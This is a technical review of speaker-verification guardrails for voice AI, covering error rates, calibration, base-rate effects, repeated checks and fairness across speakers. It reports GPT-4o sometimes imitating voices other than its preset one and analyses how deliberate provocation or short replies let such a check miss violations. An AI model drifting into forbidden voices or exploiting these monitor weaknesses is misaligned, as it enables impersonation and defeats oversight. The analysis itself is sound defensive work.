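The closest published test to a live guardrail produced high error rates. Gautam (2026), in *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*, studied voice agents that answer telephone calls and must decide within a second whether they are hearing the caller or somebody in the background. Gautam took 400 real calls, used the first 15 seconds of each as the enrolment sample, and inserted another person's speech at reduced volume into later silences. The best of five verifiers had an equal error rate of 28.7%.

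Gautam then tested the verifiers on live calls that human annotators had labelled. ECAPA-TDNN's error rate rose from 29.8% on the constructed calls to 51.3% on the live ones, no better than chance. A different system had the lowest error rate on the live calls, 30.6%. Cutting all the clips to 700 milliseconds raised the error rates of the competitive systems by a further 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points.

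Most of this difficulty probably comes from the telephone line and the faint background speech rather than from short duration alone, since ReDimNet-B4's error rate was only 11.3% on half-second VoxCeleb clips. Gautam's callers were also mostly male Hindi speakers, so sex or language rarely helped to tell two voices apart. A voice model's output is much cleaner than these calls. But many of Gautam's clips were single words such as "yes" or "okay", which voice models also produce, and if the reply ends there, a verifier has no more audio to compare.

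Speaker verification is easier when the system has ample enrolment audio and the recording is good. *Target Speaker Identification* (2026) describes a system that picks out one podcast host, Ira Glass, as he speaks. With a 57-second enrolment sample, its developers found that two half-second chunks were enough, a delay of one second. This is close to the preset-voice case, in which a developer has plenty of good recordings of a few voices. But a system tuned to one host's programmes may not work as well for other speakers.

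As with GPT-4o's classifier, a developer must either hold the audio back until the verifier has enough speech to analyze or let some forbidden speech through. At an ordinary speaking pace, a user hears about one word in half a second, two or three in a second, and seven or eight in three seconds. Whether seven words in the wrong voice do harm depends on the use. They would be an odd glitch in a conversation about recipes, but they could be enough to make a phone call from a supposed relative convincing.

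The developer can avoid part of this trade-off if the model generates speech faster than the user hears it. At twice playback speed, the model has generated three seconds of audio by the time the user has heard one and a half. The verifier can score all three seconds, and the software can stop playback before the user hears the rest. The amount of unplayed audio is smallest at the start of a reply, before any has built up.

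The threshold can also change as the speech accumulates. Under a preset-voice rule, a guardrail could start with a low threshold that blocks only voices very unlike the preset, then raise it once the score is more reliable. It would stop a man's voice in place of a woman's early, but a voice resembling the preset would get through for a few seconds. A stricter threshold at the start would often interrupt the approved voice.

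A long listening window makes the verifier slower to react when the voice changes in the middle of a reply. If the verifier always judges the last three seconds, its window still holds two seconds of the correct voice one second after the change. Yin and colleagues warn that such windows can mix two speakers in one embedding. A shorter window reacts faster but makes more mistakes. Gautam suggests combining the scores of consecutive chunks, though he had not yet tested this.

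The short-clip figures mainly apply to checks on live speech. A consent check can use the whole of both recordings. When a customer creates a new voice, a service could have the model read a full minute of text in that voice before comparing it with a protected list.

### Noise, rooms and compression

*SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) measured how six verifiers respond to damaged recordings. The study added noise to recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, and used real meetings recorded with close and distant microphones. It gave the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio. At 25 decibels the speech has about 300 times the power of the noise, and at 5 decibels about three times. The table gives equal error rates for two of the systems.

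| Recording | ReDimNet | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, no added noise | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Environmental noise, 25 decibels | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| Environmental noise, 5 decibels | 25.0% | 24.5% |
| Other people talking, 25 decibels | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Other people talking, 5 decibels | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| Meetings, close microphone (women / men) | 12.1% / 17.3% | 21.7% / 20.3% |
| Meetings, distant microphone (women / men) | 35.0% / 34.7% | 36.0% / 35.0% |

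Other voices raise error rates more than environmental noise does at the same level, presumably because they contain the kind of information the network uses. Strong echo is as harmful as other voices. With the most severe room effects Baali and colleagues simulated, ReDimNet's error rate was about 40% even when the added noise was slight.

Most of these errors should not occur when a guardrail checks a model's own output, because the software can take the audio directly from the model, before any loudspeaker, room or microphone affects it. A user who talks over the model doesn't interfere either, as long as the system keeps the two streams separate. Competing voices, echo and distant microphones, the three recording problems that produced the highest error rates in *SVeritas*, are therefore nearly irrelevant to a preset-voice check.

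Background sounds matter more for recordings that people upload. A user may read a consent statement in a kitchen with the radio on, and a platform such as YouTube has to find a cloned voice underneath music or other people's speech. Removing the noise first may not help. In Gautam's tests, DeepFilterNet, a widely used noise remover, raised the error rates of the four competitive verifiers by 2 to 5 points. He attributes this to the tool smoothing away details of the voice.

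The evidence on compression is less clear. Baali and colleagues write in their abstract that it substantially degrades performance, but their detailed results don't support this. ReDimNet's error rate was 4.69% on the original recordings and 4.65% after compression. For every system and noise condition, the error rates for three very different codecs (compression methods) are also identical to the hundredth of a percentage point. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence and suggests an error in the processing or the reporting, so these figures are best disregarded.

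Ferro Filho, Silva and colleagues (2025) tested four verifiers, including ECAPA-TDNN and ReDimNet, in *Evaluating Deep Speaker Embedding Robustness to Domain, Sampling Rate, and Codec Variations*. All four performed worse when the conditions differed from those in training. A developer can avoid the problem for generated speech by running the verifier before the audio is compressed.

### Changes of style, language and source

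Even with a clean digital signal, a verifier's error rate can rise when the model changes how it speaks, though the size of the increase varies greatly between tests. Baali and colleagues tested ReDimNet on recordings of the same people speaking normally and with the raised voice people use in noisy places. The equal error rate was 0.26% for men and 0.43% for women when both recordings were normal, and 0.50% and 0.89% when one of the two was raised. Errors roughly doubled but remained rare, perhaps because all the speakers used short sentences with the same fixed structure. The genre-shift trials of OpenSVBench, which use freer speech, gave equal error rates of 26–27% even for strong systems.

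Results on language also vary. Baali and colleagues list cross-language trials among the conditions that substantially degrade performance, but in OpenSVBench the cross-language group was not among the six hardest, although it is based on a single trial set. Training on suitable data can help a great deal. In *TidyVoice* (2026), verifiers reached an equal error rate of 0.35% after fine-tuning on speakers of 81 languages. Each of those speakers used only one language, however, so the figure doesn't show how well the verifiers recognise somebody who switches languages.

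The latest NIST evaluation, in 2024, tested changes of language and recording source together. It used telephone speech and audio from videos, in Tunisian-accented Arabic, French and English, and eleven teams took part (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, 2025). *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, gives detailed results for one team, from Johns Hopkins University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The team's main entry combined five systems and had an equal error rate of 3.60%. When the team could use only the training data NIST specified, which included little speech from videos, the rate was 5.96%.

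After the evaluation, Villalba and colleagues recalibrated their systems and measured the effects of language and source separately. With unrestricted training data, the error rate was 3.16% when both recordings were in the same language and 3.59% when the languages differed. It was 2.98% when both recordings came from the same type of source and 3.77% when one was a phone call and the other a video. The two effects differed more on NIST's weighted cost, which rose by 46% with a change of source and about 13% with a change of language.

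The small effect of language is encouraging for a guardrail on a multilingual model, but this team had adapted its scoring to the test languages, using 20 speakers that NIST supplied for development and older recordings of Tunisian Arabic. A public verifier run unchanged lacks this adaptation. The systems in OpenSVBench ran unchanged, which may explain part of the gap between 3.6% and 10%, though the recordings also differ.

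How much the source matters depends on the rule. For a preset-voice check, the developer can enrol the model's own speech, so both recordings come from the same source. For a protected list, the enrolment samples have to come from interviews, films or speeches, which the verifier compares with audio from a voice model. This is a larger change of source than any in the NIST evaluation, and its effect cannot be predicted from the published rates, because they all come from comparisons between human recordings.

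Longer enrolment samples probably won't make up for such differences. Greenberg and colleagues found that the amount of enrolment speech mattered less than they had expected, and some systems did better with three 10-second samples than with three 60-second ones. A developer who already has half a minute of a voice may gain more from recordings in other styles and languages than from more of the same kind.

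## What do the error rates mean when every output is checked?

The equal error rate (EER) is a system's error rate at the threshold where its false-accept and false-reject rates are equal. Practical systems seldom operate at that threshold, as Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero note in *VoxWatch* (2023). A guardrail's two errors also rarely do equal harm, and almost everything it checks is harmless. An EER of 1% therefore doesn't mean that a guardrail fails in 1% of conversations, or that 1% of its interruptions are mistakes.

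### Rare violations

Suppose a check misses 1% of violations and stops 1% of harmless conversations, and that one conversation in 10,000 breaks the rule. A million conversations then contain 100 violations, of which the check catches 99. It also stops 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so about 99 of every 100 stops are mistakes. The check's overall accuracy is 99%, lower than the 99.99% that software would achieve by never stopping any conversation.

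The share of interruptions that are correct is the check's precision. It depends on the miss rate $P_M$, the false alarm rate $P_A$ and the base rate $r$, the share of all conversations that break the rule:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,(1-P_M)}{r\,(1-P_M)+(1-r)\,P_A}$$

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives an equivalent formula and points out that precision for rare events drops sharply unless false positives are also very rare. For half of the interruptions in the illustration to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, roughly the base rate.

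Overlooking this dependence is known as the base-rate fallacy. The EER stays the same however rare violations are, because it combines two error rates that are each measured on only one kind of audio, so it can't reveal the problem. Precision does change with the base rate, so a precision measured on one mixture of conversations doesn't carry over to another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing this contrast in 2015.

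### What each error costs

Whether 9,999 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm they do compared with the 99 violations the check stopped. The weighted cost that NIST uses for verifiers can be rewritten for a guardrail, with $C_M$ for the harm of a missed violation and $C_A$ for the harm of a false alarm:

$$C=C_M\,r\,P_M+C_A\,(1-r)\,P_A$$

Without any check, every violation gets through and there are no false alarms, so the cost is $C_M\,r$. Dividing by this amount, much as NIST divides by the best cost achievable without listening to the audio, gives

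$$C_{norm}=P_M+\beta P_A,\qquad \beta=\frac{C_A}{C_M}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}$$

A normalised cost above 1 means that the check does more harm than it prevents. If a missed violation and a false alarm are equally harmful, $\beta$ is 9,999 in the illustration and the normalised cost is about 100. The check prevents as much harm as it causes when a missed violation is 101 times as harmful as a false alarm, because it produces 101 false alarms for every violation it catches. If a missed violation is 1,000 times as harmful, the normalised cost falls to 0.11, and the check removes almost nine-tenths of the harm.

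The developer partly controls these weights by choosing what happens after an alarm. OpenAI's classifier ends the conversation, which is fairly disruptive when the alarm is false. Software that discarded the last sentence and generated it again would turn most false alarms into short pauses, so the developer could tolerate many more of them.

### Why a threshold misfires on other audio

Once the operator has settled the costs and the base rate, the best threshold follows by arithmetic, provided that scores have a fixed meaning. Calibration is the step that gives them one. It converts a raw score into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the measure that NIST has systems report. Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021), in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*, give the resulting threshold, here in the notation of the verifier's two errors:

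$$t=\log\frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FR}}-\log\frac{P_{same}}{1-P_{same}}$$

If one output in 10,000 violates a preset-voice rule, $P_{same}$ is 0.9999. If a missed violation is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, $t$ is 6.9 minus 9.2, or −2.3. The guardrail should then stop the model only when the audio is at least ten times as probable if it came from a different speaker as if it came from the preset voice. If the two errors were equally harmful, that ratio would have to be about 10,000.

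The usual calibration method multiplies each raw score by one number and adds another. Developers fit both numbers on labelled pairs of recordings, and the method works well on similar audio. But Ferrer and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on one dataset is unlikely to suit another, even when the conditions seem very similar. Differences in recording device, language, noise, speaking style and length all shift or stretch the scores.

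The twenty invented scores from the first section illustrate the effect. At a threshold of 0.42, both error rates were 10%. If shorter clips lowered every score by 0.15, the verifier would reject three in ten same-speaker pairs at that threshold and accept no different-speaker pairs. A preset-voice check would then interrupt the approved voice three times as often. The EER would still be 10%, because researchers would measure it at a new threshold of 0.27.

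Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, found a much larger effect in a spoofing detector. Its EER was 0.21% on its original test. When they kept the threshold from that test and ran the detector on recordings from outside the laboratory, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech. The EER on those recordings was 11.2%, which looks mediocre but usable.

A verifier's threshold may not suit new kinds of audio. *Voice Conversion for Likability Control via Automated Rating of Speech Synthesis Corpora* (2025) mentions a same-speaker threshold of 0.25, but the equal-error threshold on JTES, a collection of emotional Japanese speech, was 0.48. A score of 0.4 would count as a match at the first threshold but not at the second. According to Ferrer and colleagues, in the worst cases a verifier with a badly matched threshold makes worse decisions than chance, even though it would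 do reasonably well with a threshold chosen for the new audio.

NIST's evaluations measure the loss from poor calibration as the difference between two costs. The "actual" cost is computed at thresholds that follow from the announced error costs and base rates, and the "minimum" cost at the threshold that proves best in hindsight. The error rates that Shangguan and colleagues report for OpenSVBench don't include this loss.

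Developers can calibrate separately for different conditions. In their entry to NIST's 2024 evaluation, Cumani, Silnova and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each combination of phone and video recordings (*Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24*, 2025). For one of their systems, this lowered the EER from 8.29% to 7.69%. A single correction couldn't have lowered the EER, because it wouldn't have changed the ranking of the pairs. Separate corrections can change the ranking because they move phone scores relative to video scores. Ferrer and colleagues let the correction depend on the length of each clip and on conditions that the software infers from the embeddings. Their system beat the standard one on every evaluation set, but some miscalibration remained.

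Recalibrating on live traffic without labels is riskier. Zhou and Wang tested a method that treats the highest-scoring quarter of new recordings as genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake. It reduced the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4% on one collection. On another, where 96% of the recordings were fake, it made the detector accept everything. A guardrail's traffic is far more lopsided, with perhaps one violation in 10,000.

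For a preset-voice check, the developer has a large advantage because they can generate unlimited audio in the approved voice. They can use samples in every language and style the product offers to set the threshold. A threshold set from human recordings could be wrong from the start. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) attributes part of a detector's failure on cloned voices to a threshold calibrated on real speech.

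### Hundreds of checks in one conversation

Each time a guardrail checks live speech, it may wrongly stop a harmless conversation. If each check has a false alarm rate of $p$ and the errors are independent, $k$ checks per conversation interrupt a share of $1-(1-p)^k$ of harmless conversations. For example, one check per second over five minutes of speech makes 300 checks. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check, the guardrail would interrupt about 26% of harmless conversations. To interrupt no more than 1%, it would need a rate of about 0.003%, or one false alarm in 30,000 checks.

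In practice the errors are correlated, because neighbouring checks may share audio, and the voice, language and style often stay the same throughout a conversation. In the extreme case, where either every check in a conversation gives a false alarm or none does, the guardrail interrupts 0.1% of conversations. In a less extreme case, all the false alarms occur in one language, which accounts for 1% of conversations, and 10% of the checks in that language are false alarms. The average is still 0.1% per check, but the guardrail interrupts practically every conversation in that language, which is about 1% of all conversations.

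A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring two failed checks in a row, though this lets a wrong voice speak for another second. If errors were independent, the share of interrupted conversations would fall from 26% to about 0.03%. Correlation between errors removes much of this benefit, because one error is likely to be followed by another.

Repeated checks also help catch violations. If each check misses a wrong voice 20% of the time, three independent checks all miss it only 0.8% of the time. But a wrong voice that sounds much like the preset will probably score high every time, so further checks add little.

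### Long lists of protected voices

Suppose the protected list has 1,000 people instead of the 100 in the earlier example, with the same illustrative false match rate of 0.1% per comparison. If the comparisons are independent, the guardrail flags $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, of innocent outputs. Correlation lowers this figure too. A fairly ordinary voice may resemble dozens of listed people and a distinctive one nobody, so false matches concentrate on the same outputs.

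Peri and colleagues measured the effect of list size with random lists of 5 to 1,210 celebrities from VoxCeleb1. They used 30 seconds of speech to enrol each person and five seconds for each test, and compared the highest score on the list with a threshold. One public network had an EER of 1.02% on VoxCeleb1-O. With the threshold set to miss 5% of listed speakers, its false alarm rate rose from 2.4% for 50 names to 16.1% for 500. If the comparisons had been independent, it would have reached 21.6%. Correlation between the comparisons probably explains part of the difference, but Peri and colleagues also reset the threshold for each list size, which would have held the rate down.

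Better networks produce far fewer false alarms. The team's larger network had a false alarm rate of 3.7% with 1,210 names, and calibration reduced it to 2.9%. If comparisons were independent, 3.7% would imply a false match rate of about 0.003% per comparison, far below the 0.1% in the illustration. Even so, a rate of 2.9% means 29,000 false alarms per million harmless outputs, and the system still misses one listed speaker in 20.

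The timing of the comparison therefore matters. A service that checks a new voice once, at creation, against a list of 1,000 people makes 1,000 comparisons. If it checked a conversation 300 times against the same list, it would make 300,000.

### Reading the GPT-4o figures

The precision formula can also be turned around to estimate the false alarm rate of GPT-4o's voice classifier, for which OpenAI published a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 in English. If violations make up a share $q$ of the test set,

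$$P_A=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\text{recall}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

OpenAI has not disclosed $q$, so the table shows the false alarm rate for four possible values and what each rate would mean for a million conversations with 100 violations. The 100 is again an assumption, since OpenAI hasn't published how often GPT-4o leaves its preset voice.

| Violations in the test set | Implied false alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Correct share of interruptions |
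|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4.2% | about 41,700 | 0.24% |
| One in 10 | 0.46% | about 4,600 | 2.1% |
| One in 100 | 0.042% | about 420 | 19% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.0004% | about 4 | 96% |

The published precision is consistent with every row. OpenAI gathered several kinds of deviation for the test, so violations were probably much more common there than in real use, which makes the last row unlikely. In the first row, the classifier would wrongly end one harmless conversation in 24, and users would surely have noticed. OpenAI measured performance over whole conversations, so these rates should already include the effect of repeated checks if the test conversations were as long as real ones.

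The recall of 1.0 needs a similar correction for sample size. If a classifier's true miss rate is $m$, it catches all of $n$ independent violations with probability $(1-m)^n$. This probability falls to 5% when $m$ is about $3/n$, so the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about $3/n$. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for trials in which nobody had a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

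If a system misses none of 300 test violations, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. With 3,000, the limit is 0.1%. These limits assume independent samples, so 300 clips cut from three recordings count as far fewer than 300. They also apply only to the kinds of violation in the test.

Testing on natural violations would take a lot of audio. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a violation, a developer needs about three million conversations to collect 300 violations. Someone would also have to find them without relying on the classifier, because otherwise the test would leave out the violations it missed. These difficulties may be why OpenAI included other preset voices and human recordings in its test.

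### When a mediocre check is enough

The case for the check looks stronger when we count only the violations that reach users. This residual risk is the rate at which the model breaks the rule multiplied by the check's miss rate. If a model leaves its assigned voice in one conversation in 10,000 and the check misses 10% of these cases, users hear a wrong voice in one conversation in 100,000. If the model drifted in one conversation in 100, they would hear one ten times as often, even if the check missed only 1% of cases. OpenAI reasons similarly when it calls the remaining risk "minimal", because it had observed unintended imitation only rarely and has the classifier as a second layer.

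If the model rarely drifts, the developer can also choose a more lenient threshold. In the first illustration, raising the miss rate from 1% to 10% would let through nine more violations per million conversations. If the same change cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, about 9,000 fewer harmless conversations would be flagged.

The calculation fails when someone deliberately provokes violations. The rate of one in 10,000 applies to accidents in ordinary use, but a person who wants a forbidden voice will choose inputs that make it likely and try again after each failure. If this person gets the model to break the rule in one conversation in ten, and the check still misses 10% of violations, then one conversation in 100 succeeds. Over 100 independent conversations, the chance of at least one success is 63%, and a single recording may be all the person needs. Deliberate evasion can also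 raise the check's miss rate.

The developer's calculation of residual risk also fails when the model and the check are unreliable on the same inputs. It should use the miss rate for violations that the model actually produces, which can differ greatly from the average on a test set. Suppose a check misses half of all violations in very short replies and 1% of the others. If one test violation in 20 is in a short reply, the measured miss rate is about 3.5%. If half of the model's real violations are in short replies, the true miss rate is 25.5%, and the residual risk is about seven times the calculated value.

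Something like this could happen with GPT-4o, whose accidental imitations sometimes followed very short user messages. If the model's replies to such messages also tend to be short, the classifier has the least audio to check when an imitation is most likely. The layers could also share a weakness if a developer used the same speaker embedding to train the model and to check its output. Both layers would then miss any difference between voices that the embedding doesn't capture.

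A developer can measure the residual risk directly by having people listen for wrong voices in a random sample of conversations that passed the check. By the rule of three, confirming a rate below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 sampled conversations with no wrong voices.

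## Do the errors fall evenly across speakers, languages and ways of speaking?

The score shifts that make a threshold unreliable on new audio can also occur between groups of speakers, even when the verifier separates voices equally well in each group. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.125. In group A, pairs of different speakers score 0.15 on average and pairs from the same speaker score 0.65. In group B, both averages are 0.10 higher. The curves overlap equally in each group, so the EER is 2.3% in both, but group A reaches it at a threshold of 0.40 and group B at 0.50. No single threshold can therefore give both groups equal rates of false accepts and false rejects.

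| Shared threshold | False accepts, A | False accepts, B | False rejects, A | False rejects, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.3% | 11.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.45 | 0.8% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 11.5% | 2.3% |

A study that compared the two groups by EER would find no difference between them. Error rates averaged over both groups don't show the difference either. If the groups are equally large, a threshold of 0.45 gives average false accept and false reject rates of 3.2% each, although group B has almost seven times as many false accepts as group A.

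Estevez and Ferrer (2022), in *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*, found this pattern in real speech. They selected 159 male public figures of nine nationalities from VoxCeleb, all speaking English. Accent had little effect on how well the verifiers could separate speakers. But with an older network and the standard scoring method, pairs of different men with Indian accents scored higher than pairs of different Americans, so at one shared threshold the false accept rate for Indian accents was 8.6%, about ten times the American rate. Scores for French, Italian and Spanish accents were also badly calibrated. Although German and Canadian accents were rare in the training data, their scores were much better calibrated, perhaps because these accents share more sounds with American and British English.

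Languages can differ even more. In *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials*, Reuter and Jessen (2025) ran ECAPA-TDNN on five-second clips of read speech and averaged the scores for pairs of different women speaking the same language. The average was 0.12 for English, 0.24 for French, 0.29 for Russian, 0.39 for Mandarin and 0.40 for Thai. A threshold of 0.25 would judge the average pair of Mandarin-speaking women to be the same person. The English clips came from a different collection, which may explain part of the gap, but French and Mandarin came from the same collection and still differ by 0.15. Reuter and Jessen scored only pairs of different speakers, so their results don't show how many false rejects a higher threshold would cause.

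### Languages

In some languages the verifier also separates speakers poorly, and changing the threshold can't fix that. *TidyVoice* tested verifiers trained on speech from more than 117,000 speakers in online videos. The EER was about 3% over all 81 languages, but 29.5% for Odia (spoken in eastern India), 26.7% for Czech and 15.4% for Kabyle (spoken in Algeria).

After fine-tuning on read speech in those languages, the EER fell to 0.9% for Odia, 1.6% for Czech and 0.4% for Kabyle. These figures may be too favourable, because some languages had very few test pairs and the training and test recordings came from the same volunteer project. But the larger verifier's EER also fell from 3.0% to 1.6% on recordings of English conversations from another source, a gain that familiarity with the project's recordings can't explain.

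A preset voice raises a different problem because it has to speak many languages. In *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, Buitrago and Hernando (2026) used recordings of bilingual people to measure how far a speaker's average embedding moves when they switch from Spanish to another language. The shift was smallest for Galician, at 0.43, and largest for Portuguese, at 0.79. Different speakers' embeddings also tended to move in similar directions when they switched to Portuguese. The average cosine between their shifts was 0.42, compared with 0.03 for Galician. The embedding therefore depends on the language as well as the person. Buitrago and Hernando deliberately used a verifier that depends strongly on language and trained it only briefly, so a commercial one may shift less.

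The effect of language depends on which voices the verifier has to tell apart. In *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, Hosseini-Kivanani (2026) divided the trials of a multilingual challenge by language. The EER was 0.75% in the easiest condition, where same-speaker pairs shared a language and different-speaker pairs did not, so language itself helped to distinguish them. It rose to 5.18% in the hardest condition, where same-speaker pairs were in different languages and different-speaker pairs shared one. The hardest condition can arise in a multilingual preset-voice check whenever the enrolment samples are all in one language.

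The results also got much worse on unfamiliar languages. Hosseini-Kivanani's best system had an EER of 2.2% on the development speakers and 8.4% on speakers of 38 languages that weren't in its training data.

### Sex, nationality and age

Speaker verification systems had unequal error rates before the current networks. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) reports that all 12 systems in a 2013 evaluation for mobile devices did worse for women than for men, with error rates 49% higher on average. Hutiri and Ding audited two verifiers that the organisers of a VoxCeleb competition had released as baselines. The speakers in the training data were 61% male and 29% American. At the threshold that minimised the weighted total of false accept and false reject rates across all speakers, Indian women had 13 times the average false accept rate and 1.3 times the average false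 reject rate.

Other researchers using the same data found the opposite, that verifiers did better for women. Hutiri, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *As Biased as You Measure*, attribute such contradictions partly to the choice of measure. With the verifier they tested, Indian men had an EER 12% below the average across groups, which suggests that the verifier favours them, but their minimum detection cost was 57% above average, which suggests the opposite.

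Measuring disparities as differences rather than ratios can also make them look small. At a threshold with an average false accept rate of 0.1%, the rate for Indian men was 0.5%. The difference was only 0.4 percentage points, and a common fairness score based on differences was about 0.99, where 1 means perfectly fair. But an impostor claiming to be an Indian man was five times as likely to be accepted as the average suggests. Hutiri and colleagues recommend ratios when error rates are small, which seems right for guardrails, since they need very low false alarm rates.

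The choice of test pairs can also distort comparisons between nationalities. Hutiri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in 8% to 17% of the same-speaker pairs in VoxCeleb1-H, depending on nationality, both clips come from the same recording. These pairs are trivially easy to match, so a nationality with more of them gets a lower error rate even if the system is no better at recognizing its speakers.

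More recent results don't show a consistent disadvantage for either sex. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems on volunteers' recordings from Common Voice. On clean audio, the average gap between women's and men's EERs was 0.86 percentage points. Nine systems did worse for men and three for women. Noise widened the average gap, which peaked at 4.9 points when other people's voices were 15 decibels quieter than the speaker. In that condition, the average EER was 27.0% for women and 23.6% for men. When the other voices were louder than that, the gap fell to 2.8 points.

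Sampling error could explain much of the increase. Kamel and colleagues warn that they used 5,000 trials per sex for clean audio but only 555 for each noisy condition. If the true error rate were 0.15 for both women and men, the measured error rates from two independent sets of 555 trials, half of them same-speaker pairs, would still differ by about 0.017 on average. Eight of the nine noisy conditions had gaps between 0.012 and 0.028, so only the ninth, with a gap of 0.049, clearly stands out.

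The averages also include five general speech models that were not trained to recognise speakers. Their EERs across the whole benchmark were between 33% and 42%, compared with 10% to 18% for the seven systems that were. Kamel and colleagues also say that their software could sometimes load a different network from the one named in the results, without recording the change. So their figures are better evidence that gaps vary between systems than of how large the gap is in any good verifier.

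Kamel and colleagues' results for age are similarly inconclusive. On recordings compressed with Opus, a common internet format, the average EER was 11.4% for young speakers, 13.4% for middle-aged ones and 13.2% for older ones. These figures compare age groups and don't measure the effect of aging on one person's voice. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey by Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), cites several studies in which verification became less accurate as voices changed with age, and warns that customers could lose access to their bank accounts. Verification could also be less accurate when a protected list contains old film recordings.

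*VIPBench* (2026) measures how closely the similarity scores of 11 models track listeners' judgements about whether two voices belong to the same person. The correlations for women and men differed by at most 0.014, except in one model designed for transcription. Across five sociophonetic groups, whose members share a socially patterned way of speaking, the gap between the highest and lowest correlation was 0.11 to 0.17 for every model. The same group had the lowest correlation in ten of the 11 models. This suggests that switching models wouldn't necessarily help that group, although with only 20 speakers per group, the result could reflect the particular people chosen.

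### Emotion and impaired speech

In Kamel and colleagues' tests, emotion changed error rates far more than sex did. On acted English speech, the average EER was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral. With a neutral enrolment sample, it rose to 25.6% when the new speech was fearful and 23.8% when it was angry. When the enrolment sample was also fearful, the EER for fearful speech fell to 19.1%, which removed about a third of the increase.

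The same five untrained models raise these averages, and results varied widely between systems, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.16. A good verifier probably makes far fewer errors. But for every emotion Kamel and colleagues tested, the average EER was higher when the enrolment sample was neutral than when it was in that emotion. This supports enrolling a preset voice in all the emotions it will have to express.

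For people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech unclear, the average EER was 31.8%. Kamel and colleagues took their recordings of healthy speakers from a different collection, so they can't say how much of this error rate is due to the condition itself.

### What mitigation achieves and what it costs

Developers can give rare groups more weight in training. When Estevez and Ferrer weighted nationalities equally and used a scoring method that adapts to recording conditions, the false accept rate for Indian accents fell from 8.6% to 0.5%, close to the American rate of 0.3%. But the false reject rate rose from 5.6% to 10.8%. In a consent check, this would mean far fewer clones without permission but nearly twice as many refusals of genuine requests from speakers with Indian accents. Overall performance for the most common nationalities did not get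 worse. The benefit disappeared when Estevez and Ferrer left Indian speakers out of the balanced training data, so developers can't expect balancing to help an accent that is missing from the data.

Fine-tuning on many languages, which helped the *TidyVoice* verifiers so much, made them less accurate on VoxCeleb1-O. The larger verifier's EER rose from 0.30% to 0.53%, and a smaller one's rose from 0.39% to 1.15%.

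Another method requires less computation because it corrects the embeddings without changing the network. Hosseini-Kivanani identified 30 directions in which embeddings tend to move when a person changes language, then removed them before scoring. The EER fell from 2.70% to 2.18% on the development speakers and from 8.92% to 8.40% on unseen languages. The relative reduction was about three times as large for the development speakers, perhaps because their own recordings determined which directions to remove.

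Hosseini-Kivanani also tried adversarial training, which penalises the network when a second classifier can identify the language from the embedding. This narrowed the gap between the easiest and hardest language conditions but raised the overall EER from 2.97% to 4.39%. According to Lin and colleagues, such losses are common because accent, identity and emotion are mixed together in the same sound, so trying to remove one often damages the others.

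*Fair-Gate* (Qu, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce differences between the sexes by separating information about sex from information about identity, instead of erasing it. During training, it divides the network's features between an identity branch and a sex branch, and penalises differences in loss between women and men. It then uses only the identity branch for verification.

They measured fairness with the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). Chouchane, Busch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics*, found it to be the only one of three measures that met all their criteria. At a shared threshold $\tau$,

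$$\text{GARBE}(\tau)=\alpha\,G_{FA}(\tau)+(1-\alpha)\,G_{FR}(\tau)$$

where $G_{FA}$ and $G_{FR}$ are Gini coefficients, a standard measure of inequality, for the groups' false accept and false reject rates. With two groups whose error rates are $a$ and $b$, the coefficient is $|a-b|/(a+b)$. Zero means equal rates. If both errors are equally unequal, a score of 0.11 means that the worse-off group has about 25% more errors than the other. Qu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and the threshold to an overall false accept rate of 1%.

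| Test list | ECAPA-TDNN, EER | Fair-Gate, EER | ECAPA-TDNN, GARBE | Fair-Gate, GARBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1-O | 1.12% | 0.92% | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| VoxCeleb1-E | 1.34% | 1.11% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| VoxCeleb1-H | 2.62% | 2.25% | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Fair-Gate was more accurate on all three lists and fairer on the two large ones. The disparity grew on VoxCeleb1-O, but that list has only 40 speakers, so a few unusual voices can change the result. Adversarial training to remove sex information did not improve fairness on any of the lists.

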